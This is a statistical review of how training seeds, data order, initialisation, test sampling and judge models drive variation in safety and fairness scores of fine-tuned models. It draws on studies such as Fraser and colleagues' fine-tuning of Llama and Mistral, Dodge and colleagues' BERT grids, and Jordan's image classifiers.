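Harmfulness rates varied most between seeds when Llama was fine-tuned on Dolly. After four epochs, at temperature 0.7, the five runs had rates between 73% and 82%, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. Someone who trained with only one seed could have reported either number, but even the safest run was clearly less safe than the original model.

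The answers in the training data had a much larger effect. In a control experiment, Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers, again with five seeds per dataset. Harmfulness ended up far lower than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, it fell below the original model's level after one epoch and finished slightly above it. The weight compression, LoRA adapter and optimiser were the same in both experiments, so they can't account for most of the increase in harmfulness. A likely explanation is that the model already assigned high probability to its own answers, so training had little to change.

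OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned through the company's online service, did not show this increase. The fine-tuned models were safer on average than the original, although the five Alpaca runs differed a lot. The service's log recorded a safety check after training, and the team suspects that OpenAI adds safeguards during fine-tuning or when the model answers. Outside experimenters cannot separate the effect of such safeguards from that of the data. Because one run cost $17.42 on Alpaca and $37.95 on Dolly, the team used five seeds only for Alpaca.

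### What a nine-point spread implies

The highest and lowest of five independent draws from a normal distribution differ by 2.33 standard deviations on average. A spread of nine points therefore suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points (9/2.33) and a variance of about 15.

Some of this variance comes from the test. At a rate of 77.5%, the binomial formula √(p(1 − p)/N) gives a standard error of 2.0 points for 440 requests, or a variance of 4. Subtracting this leaves a variance of 11 for training, or a standard deviation of 3.3 points. If these estimates are taken at face value, at least 70% of the variance in this recipe came from training.

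This estimate is probably too high, because Fraser and colleagues chose the most extreme example. The main experiment had 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch at temperature 0.7. If all 20 were independent and had the same true standard deviation, the widest spread would typically be about 4 standard deviations rather than 2.33. A nine-point spread would then imply a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, hardly more than the binomial figure, and the part due to training would shrink to about 1 point.

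Neither calculation is quite right. The five epochs of a run share most of their history, so there were fewer than 20 independent chances to get a wide spread. If there were only four, one for each recipe, the widest range would typically be 3.2 standard deviations, which implies a total standard deviation of 2.8 points. The true spread may also differ between recipes, and then the widest band is more likely to come from a recipe that really is more variable. Even if the widest band hadn't been selected, five runs would leave a lot of uncertainty, because a range of nine points is compatible, at the 95% level, with a standard deviation anywhere from 2.1 to 10.6 points.

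The binomial figure is also an upper limit on the noise. It treats every request as if the model fulfilled it with the same probability, but many requests get the same response nearly every time. If qₘ is the probability that the model fulfils request m, and S² is the variance of these probabilities across the requests, the noise variance for a fixed set of N requests is

[p(1 − p) − S²]/N.

If every request had a certain outcome, S² would equal p(1 − p) and there would be no noise at all.

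Larsen's counts of label flips give a rough estimate of the actual noise. If an answer to a request gets one of two labels with probability q, the probability that five answers don't all get the same label is 1 − q⁵ − (1 − q)⁵. The variance of a single label, q(1 − q), is always between 0.20 and 0.27 times that probability. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of prompts changed their label at least once in five tries. On a test of 440 requests, the noise would therefore have a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.2 points. At temperature 0, it would be 0.5 to 0.9 points. These figures come from other models and prompts, so they show only the likely scale.

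The standard deviation due to training in the most variable recipe could therefore be between one and nearly four points. Fraser and colleagues show the other spreads only as shaded bands in graphs, so the published numbers are not enough to narrow this range.

Bands from minimum to maximum are also hard to compare between studies because the expected range grows with the number of runs. It is 1.13 standard deviations for two runs, 1.69 for three, 2.33 for five and 3.08 for ten, so a study with ten seeds will normally show a wider band than a study of the same recipe with three. The band also depends entirely on the lowest and highest runs and doesn't show where the others lie between them. A standard deviation has neither problem, and a list of the individual scores would be better still.

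### Testing one model five times

Fraser and colleagues also tested one fine-tuned model from each recipe five times at temperature 0.7. The judge ran at temperature 0, so nearly all the variation came from the model's answers. The fine-tuned models' scores generally varied more than those of the original models. In one example, a fine-tuned Llama scolded the user for asking it to insult Asian students, then wrote xenophobic abuse when given the same request again.

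These repeats and the runs with different seeds both produce bands from five scores, so their widths can be compared. But the seed bands at temperature 0.7 include variation from both training and sampling, since each model's answers were sampled too. Subtracting the variance between repeated tests from the variance between runs gives an estimate of the training variance. Subtracting the band widths does not, because only variances add up.

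Fraser and colleagues attribute all of the variation at temperature 0 to the training seed. This is nearly true but probably not exactly, because Larsen still found changed labels at that setting.

The fine-tuned Llama models were slightly but consistently more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0. Mistral showed no visible difference. Fraser and colleagues warn that a researcher with only one Llama run might have reached another conclusion, because the bands for the two temperatures overlap considerably. The overlap makes the comparison look weaker than it is, because they tested the same five runs at both temperatures, and subtracting one score from the other cancels any seed effect common to both. The warning applies fully when different runs are tested at different temperatures, as happens when a reader compares two papers. Benchmark papers have used temperatures of 0.01, 0.7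 and 1.0.

### Dividing the seed

The five runs of each recipe used different seeds, and the team reshuffled the data before each run. The runs therefore differed in data order and presumably in the starting values of the LoRA adapter. The results can't separate the effects of these two differences or their interaction.

The experiment also could not measure the effect of data sampling, because the Dolly runs used the whole filtered dataset and the Alpaca runs appear to have shared one random subset. If training on a different Alpaca subset would have made the model several points safer, these five runs would not have shown it.

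A crossed version could start with Llama on Dolly, where the spread was widest. The experimenter would generate five shuffle orders, each a complete list of batches for all five epochs, and five sets of starting values for the adapter. Saving both to files is safer than relying on seed numbers, since another part of the program may draw from the same random generator. Training every order with every initialisation would take 25 runs. Repeating five of them from identical files would measure the noise from the hardware and bring the total to 30. Fraser and colleagues also trained 30 open-model runs, spread over six combinations of model and training data.

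The experimenter would then run the safety test several times on every final model at temperature 0.7. They should choose in advance which epoch to analyse, because picking the one with the widest spread exaggerates the variance. For Alpaca, the design would also need several subsets of the data, each with its own shuffle orders.

This experiment's 30 runs on one recipe would provide no evidence about Mistral, and its five orders would give only a rough estimate of the variance due to order. But a developer could use the results to decide whether to try several initialisations or average over shuffle orders.

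### Choosing what to repeat

A researcher with more computing power could train more models, add more test requests, use more judges or repeat the test. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and other psychologists developed for test scores, is a method for choosing among these options.

Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, explains the method for language models that grade essays and other texts. The researcher first chooses the *object of measurement*, which is what the scores are supposed to distinguish. The *facets* are the conditions that could reasonably have been different, such as the judge or the wording of its instructions. A *generalizability study*, or G-study, estimates a variance component for each facet and interaction. A *decision study*, or D-study, then uses those components to predict how precise other designs would be.

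In fine-tuning, what counts as error depends on whether the object of measurement is a recipe or a single set of weights. Differences between runs of the same recipe are error when we compare the safety of two recipes. But if a company wants to know whether the model it is about to release is safe, those differences are irrelevant, and training ten more models would not help.

When the recipe is the object, suppose that r runs each answer p prompts k times. The variance of the average harmfulness rate is

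V(run)/r + V(run × prompt)/(rp) + V(answer)/(rpk) + V(prompt)/p.

V(answer) is the variance between repeated answers to the same prompt. The last term applies only to claims about harmful requests in general, and it cancels in a comparison of two recipes on the same fixed prompts. More runs reduce the first three terms, while more repeated answers per prompt reduce only the third.

Reveron-Fonseca applied this approach to agents that search a small grid world for a red ball. The training seeds correspond to fine-tuning runs, the maps to test prompts, and repeated games on one map to repeated answers. Some agents had a network with memory and others had one without. On the 64 test maps, the components for the network without memory were as follows.

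| Source | Variance for one game | Share | Variance for a 64-map score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.0032 | 1% | 0.0032 | 58% |
| Seed × map | 0.0184 | 8% | 0.0003 | 5% |
| Repeated games | 0.1313 | 54% | 0.0021 | 37% |
| Map | 0.0911 | 37% | the same for all agents | – |

The seed explains about 1% of the variance in single games but 58% of the variance between the agents' scores. The share rises because averaging over 64 maps divides the variance from the interaction and the noise by 64. It doesn't reduce the variance from the seed, because all of an agent's games come from the same training run.

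In the D-study, the best design depends on the claim being tested. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between the two networks takes 43 pairs of runs if each agent plays the maps once. Playing them three times reduces this only to 36, because most of the variance is between seeds. For the yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, three repeats cut the number of pairs needed to detect a 10-point difference from 93 to 46. Replaying the saved agents changed that verdict for 8 of the 30 runs with memory. Repeating a safety evaluation could also change its result if it only reports whether a model is above or below a threshold.

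More seeds or repeats help little when there are too few maps. Variation between maps alone gives the memory-free network's average success on new maps a margin of error of 7.4 points, so no number of training runs could reduce the margin to 5 points without more maps. Similarly, testing whether a recipe is safe for harmful requests in general requires a large and varied set of requests.

As Reveron-Fonseca notes, these components are specific to tiny networks in one game. Each seed set the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the agent's random actions together. Six runs that Reveron-Fonseca repeated on the same laptop processor ended with exactly the same weights, so the experiment lacked the variation between identical runs that can complicate fine-tuning.

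The same calculation for Llama on Dolly shows why it matters how much of the nine-point spread comes from training and how much from test noise. The next table keeps the 440 requests fixed and sets the noise variance to its binomial limit of 4. The training variance is 11 if the spread is taken at face value, or 1 if the estimate allows for this band having been chosen as the widest of 20. The entries are standard errors of the recipe's average harmfulness, in percentage points.

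| Design | Training variance 11 | Training variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 runs, tested once | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| 5 runs, tested five times | 1.54 | 0.60 |
| 10 runs, tested once | 1.22 | 0.71 |

Doubling the number of runs is clearly better if the training variance is large, but if it is small, testing the existing runs five times is more precise and usually takes much less compute. A pilot with a few runs and a few repeated tests of each could show which case is closer to the truth.

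Repeating the same measurement can also give false confidence. In a simulation by Kishore, three models rated 120 student texts five times with each of four versions of the instructions. Repeated ratings from one model with one set of instructions had a reliability of about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But when other models and instructions counted as equally acceptable, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74. Five repeats raised this to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two sets of instructions raised it to 0.88. Kishore also built in a bias towards longer texts, which did not show up in any of the reliability figures.

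### Where the variance in safety scores comes from

Several recent papers have decomposed safety test scores. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, varied how they ran five tests of truthfulness, bias, toxicity and needless refusals on three open models. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six commercial and open models directly and inside *scaffolds*, programs that organise several calls to a model to complete a task. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, focused on the judges.

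| Source | What varied | Outcome analysed | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Model, prompt template, sampling, worked examples | Average over about 295 questions | 11–23% |
| Gringras | Model, benchmark, scaffold | One yes-or-no result | 78% |
| Messing | Item, judge, judge's instructions, temperature, repeat | Average of judges' labels | Under 0.5% each for repeats and for higher-order interactions |
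| Larsen | Model, temperature, sampling seed | Changes in the label of one prompt | Not a variance decomposition |

These experiments all tested finished models and did not vary the training run. The seeds in Larsen's title control how a model samples its answers. A "model" effect in this work is the difference between models such as Qwen and Mistral. It combines differences in the developers' recipes with random variation in the single run each developer released, and no analysis of these data can separate the two.

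The unexplained share in Gringras's data is large mostly because the analysis uses individual yes-or-no results. Suppose a model responds safely 70% of the time in one condition and 80% in another. Each result is recorded as 0 or 1, so even knowing both rates exactly leaves most of the variation unexplained. With equal numbers of results in both conditions, the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and the variance between the conditions is 0.05² = 0.0025. The condition therefore explains only 1.3% of the variance, although a ten-point difference in safety could be very important.

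The scaffolds are a real example. Compared with direct use, two of the three lowered the average safety rate by 0.8 points each, and the third, called map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3. The four averages, including the one for direct use, have a variance of 8.7 squared points. A single yes-or-no result with a rate near 74%, roughly the average here, has a variance of about 1,900. The first variance is just under 0.5% of the second, which matches the share of variance that Gringras reports for scaffolds. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance, and differences between models explained 1.5%.

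Randomness accounts for only part of the remaining 78%, because some questions are harder than others for every model and the analysis had no separate factor for questions. The 2,617 questions, six models and four configurations made 62,808 possible combinations, and 60,112 results were scored, so each combination got at most about one answer. That is too few to distinguish a model that always fails a question from one that fails it half the time.

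A small average effect can also hide large, opposite effects on individual models. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question into parts for several model calls, most of which omit the multiple-choice options. On one test of whether models flatter the user, the scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 less safe by 16.8 points and Llama 4 safer by 18.8, an average gain of only 1 point.

Gringras also used generalizability theory to test whether one combined safety score could rank the models reliably. The estimated reliability was 0.25, but with only five models in this part of the analysis, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88. Expanding the design to eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise the estimate only to 0.51. The interval is too wide to show that the combined score is useless, and Gringras doesn't claim that it does.

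Li and colleagues found a smaller unexplained share because they analysed average scores instead of single answers. They also averaged over five repeats whenever the model sampled its answers. On their four tests, the model explained 2% to 25% of the variance, and the separate effects of the prompt template, sampling method and number of worked examples together explained 19% to 35%. Interactions explained 41% to 54%. Since they had only one score for each combination, the unexplained part contains both noise and more complicated interactions.

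The way a safety test is run can determine which model appears safest. On XSTest, a test of needless refusals, Li and colleagues could produce all six possible rankings of their three models by changing only the test setup. In another case, a model's truthfulness score changed by 47 points depending on whether they scored the answer it wrote or the option it gave the highest probability. A difference in scoring code could therefore produce a gap between two fine-tuned models that would normally look like strong evidence about their training recipes.

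### How much the judge contributes

Messing used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and collected answers from four chat models. Three answers dropped out, leaving 141. Three judge models labelled each answer under different instructions and temperatures, with repeats. Since the answers were fixed, the repeats measured only the noise in the judging.

Differences in the judges' average strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety score. Disagreement about particular answers added 16.7%, and differences in how the judges reacted to the instructions added 12.4%. Differences between the answers within each hazard category accounted for 20.8%. About 94% of the labels were "safe", and most of the disagreement was about the few borderline answers.

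These are shares of the variance of an average, so they cannot be compared directly with the shares Gringras reports for single results. Repeated judging was a large source of variance for individual answers in Messing's data too. Averaging over 141 answers and many repeats almost eliminated this variance, while the differences between three judges shrank only by a factor of three.

The ordinary standard error accounts only for the number of answers. In Messing's safety and political examples, it was 53% to 70% smaller than one that included the other sources of error. Using three judges and three sets of instructions instead of one of each would halve the standard error for nine times the cost. The full design, with five sets of instructions and eight repeats, would cost 120 times as much and reduce the error by only another 5%. The exact figures are uncertain because three judges are too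 few for a good estimate of the variance among judges.

A fine-tuning study can avoid part of this problem by using the same judge for every run. Any excess strictness then cancels when recipes are compared, unless the judge is stricter with one recipe's style of answer than with another's. Messing's model leaves out this interaction between the tested model and the judge.

Fraser and colleagues found some evidence that such an interaction matters. Their judge had agreed well with human labels in its original validation, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. For requests involving hate speech, they also measured the toxicity of the fulfilled answers with Google's Perspective API, which scores text from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on Dolly made Mistral's fulfilled answers more toxic on average. The toxicity of Llama's answers changed much less, although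 its harmfulness rate rose with further training.

When asked for insults to use against a relative at dinner, Mistral supplied a list with a toxicity of 0.90, and Llama wrote a vague remark about the economy with a toxicity of 0.04. The judge counted both as fulfilling the request. Incoherent answers can mislead a judge in a similar way. If some training runs produce more of them than others, the judge's mistakes will look like differences in safety between seeds. If all the answers are saved, a second judge can check for this later without retraining.

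## Shuffle order against initialisation

Fraser and colleagues' runs cannot show whether shuffle order or initialisation mattered more. Other researchers have varied the two separately, but they measured accuracy or loss rather than safety.

### A grid of 625 runs

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, paired each initialisation with each shuffle order while fine-tuning BERT, an early language model from Google. They used the large version, which has 340 million weights. For each task they added an output layer of 2,048 randomly initialised weights, or 0.0006% of the total. All the other weights started from the same pretrained values.

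The experiments covered four tasks: recognising paraphrases, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, judging grammar, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The first three tasks each combined 25 initialisations with 25 orders, for 625 runs per task. The sentiment task, which has far more training data, combined 15 of each, for 225 runs.

Dodge and colleagues then calculated how much the scores varied when they fixed one seed and changed the other. The two kinds of variation were nearly equal, so they concluded that initialisation and order contribute comparably. Their figures can also be used to estimate roughly the separate effect of each. When initialisation is fixed, the remaining variance comes from order, the interaction between the two and any other noise. Subtracting this from the total variance leaves the separate effect of initialisation, and the same calculation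 with order fixed gives the separate effect of order.

| Task | Standard deviation, both vary | Only order varies | Only initialisation varies | Share of initialisation | Share of order | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 10% | 6% | 84% |
| Inference | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 | 9% | 6% | 86% |
| Grammar | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 21% | 12% | 68% |
| Sentiment | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 | 0% | 27% | 73% |

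Shuffle order and initialisation account for comparable shares of the variance in the first three tasks, but most of the variance is not due to either one alone. Their separate shares are more likely to be too high than too low, because the published figures average standard deviations rather than variances. The remaining variance includes the interaction between shuffle order and initialisation. Because each combination was run only once, it also includes any hardware noise, and the effect of dropout unless one of the two seeds determined the dropout masks.

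Failed runs explain part of this pattern. In the three smaller tasks, some models scored barely better than always guessing the more common answer. If an order causes a failure with one initialisation but not another, the drop in score counts as interaction. But the remainder is also large for sentiment, where scores varied far less.

Dodge and colleagues also report that the best and worst seeds differed significantly for both initialisation and data order in every task, with p-values from 0.000002 to 0.033. However, they picked those seeds after seeing the averages. Even if all the seeds were equally good, comparing the best with the worst would typically give a p-value of about 0.008 with 25 seeds and about 0.02 with 15. Only three of the eight p-values are far below these levels: those for initialisation in the paraphrase and inference tasks, and for order in the sentiment task. Some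 seeds do seem better on average, but the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

### Why order matters under AdamW

Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, explains one way that order affects the result with AdamW, the usual optimiser for fine-tuning. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

If the learning rate η is so small that the weights hardly move over 16 training steps, each batch has about the same gradient wherever it comes in the sequence. Plain gradient descent subtracts η times each gradient, and the sum of 16 gradients is the same in any order. Two orders still give slightly different final weights, because each step moves the weights a little and so changes the later gradients. That change is proportional to η, and the later steps multiply it by η again. The difference between two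 orders is therefore proportional to η², and its variance to η⁴.

AdamW moves the weights along a running average of past gradients, called *momentum*. Leaving out the separate scaling that AdamW applies to each weight, the update is

mₜ = 0.9 mₜ₋₁ + 0.1 gₜ

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η mₜ.

A gradient contributes 0.1 of its value to its own step, 0.09 to the next, 0.081 to the one after that, and so on. If it arrives at step r of 16, its total contribution by the end of the window is 1 − 0.9^(17 − r), which is 0.815 for the first batch and 0.100 for the last. If eight batches of mathematics come before eight batches of code, mathematics gets a total weight of 5.8 and code gets 2.9, and reversing the order swaps these weights.

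The difference between orders is now proportional to η itself, and its variance to η². Halving the learning rate divides the variance by four, whereas under plain gradient descent it would divide it by sixteen. For random orders of K batches, Sweeney's leading term for the variance is

η² × K/(K − 1) × V × σ².

V is the sum of the squared distances of the position weights from their mean. It is zero for plain gradient descent and about 0.76 for the 16-step window. σ² is the variance between batches in how much their gradients raise or lower the measured outcome. Order therefore matters more when the batches differ more in their effect on that outcome.

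To test this, Sweeney saved a partly trained Pythia-1B model and trained it from that point in different data orders at several learning rates. The variance grew with the learning rate to the power of 1.83 under AdamW, 2.00 under simple momentum and 4.00 under plain gradient descent. When the momentum's memory grew longer as the learning rate fell, the exponent returned to almost 4. This is strong evidence that the optimiser's memory causes the difference.

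The calculation applies to a short window. Momentum applies the rest of a late gradient's weight over the following steps, so part of the difference between orders disappears if training continues. Reshuffling also lets the effects of successive windows partly cancel, while a consistent arrangement, such as putting all the safety data last, lets them build up.

Sweeney therefore also measured the effect in complete runs, comparing two training mixtures for Llama-3.2-1B, one with equal parts mathematics and code and the other with a 70/30 split. Each mixture had 25 LoRA runs of 512 steps with different shuffles. The outcome was the loss on held-out text, which measures how well the model predicts that text. The last column below uses the earlier formula to estimate how many runs are needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power.

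| Learning rate | Average gap in loss | Standard deviation between shuffles | Pairs that reverse the average result | Runs needed per mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | +0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | +0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% | 174 |

Someone who trained each mixture once could easily have picked the wrong one, and at the highest learning rate this was almost as likely as picking the right one. The average gap at that learning rate is only about 1.1 standard errors from zero, so even its sign is uncertain. The percentages come from all 625 pairings of the 25 runs of each mixture, so they are less precise than 625 independent comparisons would be.

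The standard deviation between shuffles rose 3.8 times when the learning rate rose fourfold, close to the proportional increase the theory predicts. But all the gaps in loss are tiny, and Sweeney did not measure refusals. The theory would apply to a harmfulness rate if that rate varied smoothly with small changes in the weights, but the size of the effect would depend on how much the batches differ in their influence on refusals, which nobody can work out from the held-out loss.

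### One source can reproduce most of the variance

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) varied initialisation and shuffle order separately in language models of 300 million weights, trained from scratch on 200 million tokens. Unusually, these were the only sources of randomness, and repeating a run with both fixed gave identical results. The study trained five models in each condition and measured their loss on held-out text.

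The standard deviation was 0.008207 when both sources varied, 0.007605 when only the initialisation varied and 0.007213 when only the order varied. In terms of variance, initialisation alone reproduced 86% of the total and order alone reproduced 77%. The two percentages add up to 163% because both conditions include the interaction. In units of 10⁻⁵, the calculation is:

- V(O) + V(I) + V(OI) = 6.74 (both vary)
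- V(I) + V(OI) = 5.78 (only initialisation varies)
- V(O) + V(OI) = 5.20 (only order varies)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.95 for order, or 14% of the total. Subtracting the third from the first gives 1.53 for initialisation, or 23%. The remaining 4.25, or 63%, is the interaction.

Five runs per condition are far too few to establish these shares. The standard error of the interaction's share is about 108 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no interaction. If there were no interaction and each source contributed half of the variance, varying the initialisation alone would still give at least 86% of the total variance in about 31% of experiments of this size. Reducing the standard error to ten points would take roughly 470 runs per condition.

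Kim and colleagues found further support for this when they combined the predictions of several models, which helps more when the models make different mistakes. Combining models that differed only in order or only in initialisation gave most of the benefit of combining models that differed in both, so changing one source seems to be enough to produce substantially different models.

A much larger experiment leaves little doubt that this can happen. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained small image classifiers with separate seeds for the initialisation, the order and the random changes made to the training images, with 4,000 runs per condition. After 64 epochs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points when all three seeds varied and 0.158 when only the initialisation seed did. Varying only the order or only the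 image changes also produced about as much variance as varying all three.

Varying initialisation alone reproduced 97.5% of the variance, so effects that don't involve initialisation can account for at most about 2.5%. The same reasoning applies to each of the other two sources, so a random-effects model would assign almost all the variance to the interaction of all three.

Jordan traces this to training's extreme sensitivity to small changes. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 and then training for 128 epochs produced a model that disagreed with the original on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for two models with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch had a similar effect. When training is this sensitive, the sources of randomness are interchangeable because any small change leads to a different model.

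This sensitivity takes time to develop. After four epochs, varying only the initialisation gave a standard deviation of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when everything varied. Fine-tuning often lasts only a few epochs but starts from a model that has already been trained extensively, so these image classifiers are an imperfect guide to it.

The image generators in *The FID Lottery* show a smaller excess of the same kind. The next table gives the variance that each source produced alone, as a percentage of the variance when all sources varied.

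| Study | Initialisation alone | Order alone | Third source alone | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and colleagues, grammar | 88% | 79% | – | 168% |
| Kim and colleagues | 86% | 77% | – | 163% |
| *The FID Lottery* | 45% | 25% | 59% (noise added in training) | 129% |
| Jordan, 64 epochs | 98% | about 100% | about 100% (image changes) | about 300% |

*The FID Lottery* also measures the interaction more directly, in a crossed experiment that combined ten initialisations with 15 pairings of a data order and a training-noise seed. Of the 150 runs, 148 succeeded. The ranking of the initialisations had an average correlation of 0.36 between two pairings, whereas a constant effect of initialisation would have produced the same ranking in every pairing. The initialisation with the best average came first in only five of the 15 pairings, and most of the ten ranked in the top three in some pairings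 and the bottom three in others. The pairings had almost no consistent ranking across initialisations.

If we treat these rank correlations as ordinary correlations, initialisation accounts for roughly 36% of the variance, the pairings for about 1% and the interaction for 63%. The 63% also includes a little noise from hardware and image sampling. It happens to match the estimate from Kim and colleagues' 15 models, but the grid is much stronger evidence for it.

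Dodge and colleagues found that one initialisation ranked first in two tasks, second in another and third in the last, and they suggested that some initialisations may be good in general. The image generators, by contrast, had no initialisation that was reliably best even within one task.

### What "due to the seed" can mean

Suppose two people each toss a coin and win a prize if the coins match. Once either coin is fixed, the other determines whether they win. Yet neither coin has a better side, because heads and tails each win half the time. All the variance in the outcome comes from the interaction between the coins, so it makes no sense to ask which coin is responsible for more of it.

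Training is less extreme, but "the variation is due to initialisation" can still mean several things. In estimates from Kim and colleagues, varying only the initialisation reproduces 86% of the variance, while fixing it and varying the order removes only 23%. Both figures are correct, and a paper could report either as the contribution of initialisation.

A developer who wants more predictable refusals needs the smaller figure, because it measures how much fixing the initialisation would reduce variation in future runs. Someone who wants a varied set of models to test needs the larger one, because changing one seed is enough to produce that much variation. Dividing the interaction equally would give 54% to initialisation and 46% to order. These shares would add up to 100%, but fixing either source alone would not reduce variation by its share.

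The size of the interaction also determines whether a seed that worked well in one run is likely to work in others. If initialisation had a large separate effect, a developer could find starting values that preserved refusals and reuse them with new shuffles. If the interaction dominates, the same starting values may do badly with the next shuffle. The developer can still test several finished models and keep the safest, but that model's combination of starting values and shuffle may not work again if the training data changes.

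Fixing every seed can make a run repeatable, but the result is still only one of the outcomes the recipe can produce. If that outcome is unusually harmful, repeating the run exactly will not show that it is unusual.

### Repeating a run with identical seeds

Jordan found that changing the numerical precision of only the first training step had about the same effect as altering one weight. Rounding differences on a GPU act like these small disturbances, so in principle they could reproduce nearly all of the variance on their own.

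In *The FID Lottery*'s 24 repeated runs of image generators, the final weights typically differed by 5% to 6% of their overall size, and by 33% in one case. Despite this, the models' image scores were so similar that the hardware accounted for only about 1% of the variance between ordinary runs. Even this estimate may be too high, since the randomness in generating the test images could explain most of it.

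Part of the contrast comes from what each experiment measured. Jordan's comparison counted individual predictions, and two models can disagree on many of them while having the same average. Repeating a fine-tuning run could likewise change which harmful requests a chat model complies with without changing its overall harmfulness rate. These experiments don't show whether LoRA fine-tuning behaves more like the image classifiers or the image generators.

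### When order dominates

In some experiments, shuffle order matters far more than initialisation. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network with 64 hidden neurons to predict income from US census data. They measured how much its true and false positive rates differed between women and men. Each condition had 50 runs of 300 epochs.

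Varying only the shuffle order produced about as wide a range of fairness scores as varying both the order and the initialisation, while varying only the initialisation produced a much narrower range. The scores also rose and fell from one epoch to the next. Between two runs with the same order but different initialisations, the scores had an average correlation of 0.94 across epochs. The correlation was 0.04 when the runs had the same initialisation but different orders. Other datasets and fairness measures gave similar results, although a dropout rate of 30% reduced the same-order correlation to 0.80.

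The most recent batches had the strongest influence on fairness scores. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 checkpoints from different runs and trained them further on the same sequence of batches. The checkpoints' fairness scores converged within an epoch. Predictions were least stable for women with high incomes, the group with the fewest training examples.

Deliberately moving examples so that the last batches had equal numbers of women with high and low incomes made the network about as fair as established methods for reducing bias did. An unfavourable arrangement of the same examples made it less fair. Overall accuracy changed little in either case.

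This is consistent with Sweeney's calculation, in which the last batches in a window have the least weight, because the two effects act over different lengths of time. Momentum delays a batch's influence by some tens of steps, while over hundreds of steps, later updates can override earlier ones.

Ganesh and colleagues propose testing many checkpoints of a single run instead of retraining, because the fairness scores of successive epochs in one run had almost the same distribution as the final scores of 200 separate runs. But they used epochs 100 to 300, when accuracy had long been stable. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned for five epochs, during which harmfulness was still changing, so differences between those checkpoints would reflect the progress of training as well as random variation.

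The speech recognition experiments of Ginjala and colleagues are closer to LoRA fine-tuning. The seed explained most of the variance in their main fairness measure, much more than audio compression did. Every run started from the same released adapter weights, so the seed changed only the shuffle order and the dropout masks, not the initialisation.

To separate these, Ginjala and colleagues repeated four of the seeds without dropout. The standard deviation fell to 78% of its previous value for the main measure and to between 92% and 96% for three others. They conclude that dropout was not the dominant source of the variation. However, the variance of the main measure fell to 61% of its previous value, so removing dropout may have eliminated more than a third of it, though four runs are too few to be sure.

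Shuffle order is the most likely cause of the remaining variation, but the team did not force the GPUs to compute deterministically, so hardware noise may have contributed. The experiment also cannot show whether order or initialisation matters more, because initialisation never changed.

Training for three epochs instead of one, with a new shuffle each epoch, increased the standard deviation of the main measure by a factor of 1.2. Using more varied data and about twice as much of it made the seed less important relative to compression. Varying the seed produced a larger standard deviation than varying the compression in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of speech, but in only six with 960 hours.

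These studies give no general ranking of order and initialisation. In the small network Ganesh and colleagues studied, different starting values led to nearly the same behaviour once the order was fixed, so the two factors interacted little. Larger networks can preserve or amplify differences in their starting values. The ranking may also depend on the outcome measured, since a gap between two groups can change while overall accuracy stays the same. A harmfulness rate resembles such a gap in that the training loss on harmless examples does not directly control it. A strong effect of order on safety is therefore plausible, but testing it would require safety experiments in which models share only their order or only their initialisation.

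### Lucky seeds and real differences

Jordan argues that a difference in test scores, treated so far as a difference between models, is often only luck. A test contains only some of the possible questions, and each trained model gets slightly different questions wrong. One model can score higher because more of its mistakes happen to fall outside the test, even if it is no better on new questions. This can happen even when each model always gives the same answers, so repeating the test does not remove this luck.

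Jordan trained 60,000 image classifiers and split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The models that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average on the other. The standard deviation in accuracy between runs was about 0.15 points on the whole test set, but only an estimated 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images. About 95% of the variance between runs was therefore specific to the test images.

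The estimate comes from a simple correction. For n questions,

real variance = n/(n − 1) × [variance of the test scores − (1/n²) Σ vᵢ],

where vᵢ is the variance between runs in the result on question i, with each result recorded as 0 or 1. The sum gives the variance that would occur if the runs' mistakes on different questions were independent. In the terms of generalizability theory, it removes the interaction between runs and questions and keeps the difference between runs that would show up on any similar test.

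Suppose several runs of a recipe have harmfulness rates with a standard deviation of 3 points on a 440-request safety test, and the average vᵢ is 0.10 (invented numbers). The second term is 0.10/440, or 2.3 squared points. Subtracting it from the variance of 9 leaves 6.7, so the standard deviation of the real differences is 2.6 points. This calculation requires the label of every answer from every run, which is another reason to publish more than the overall rates.

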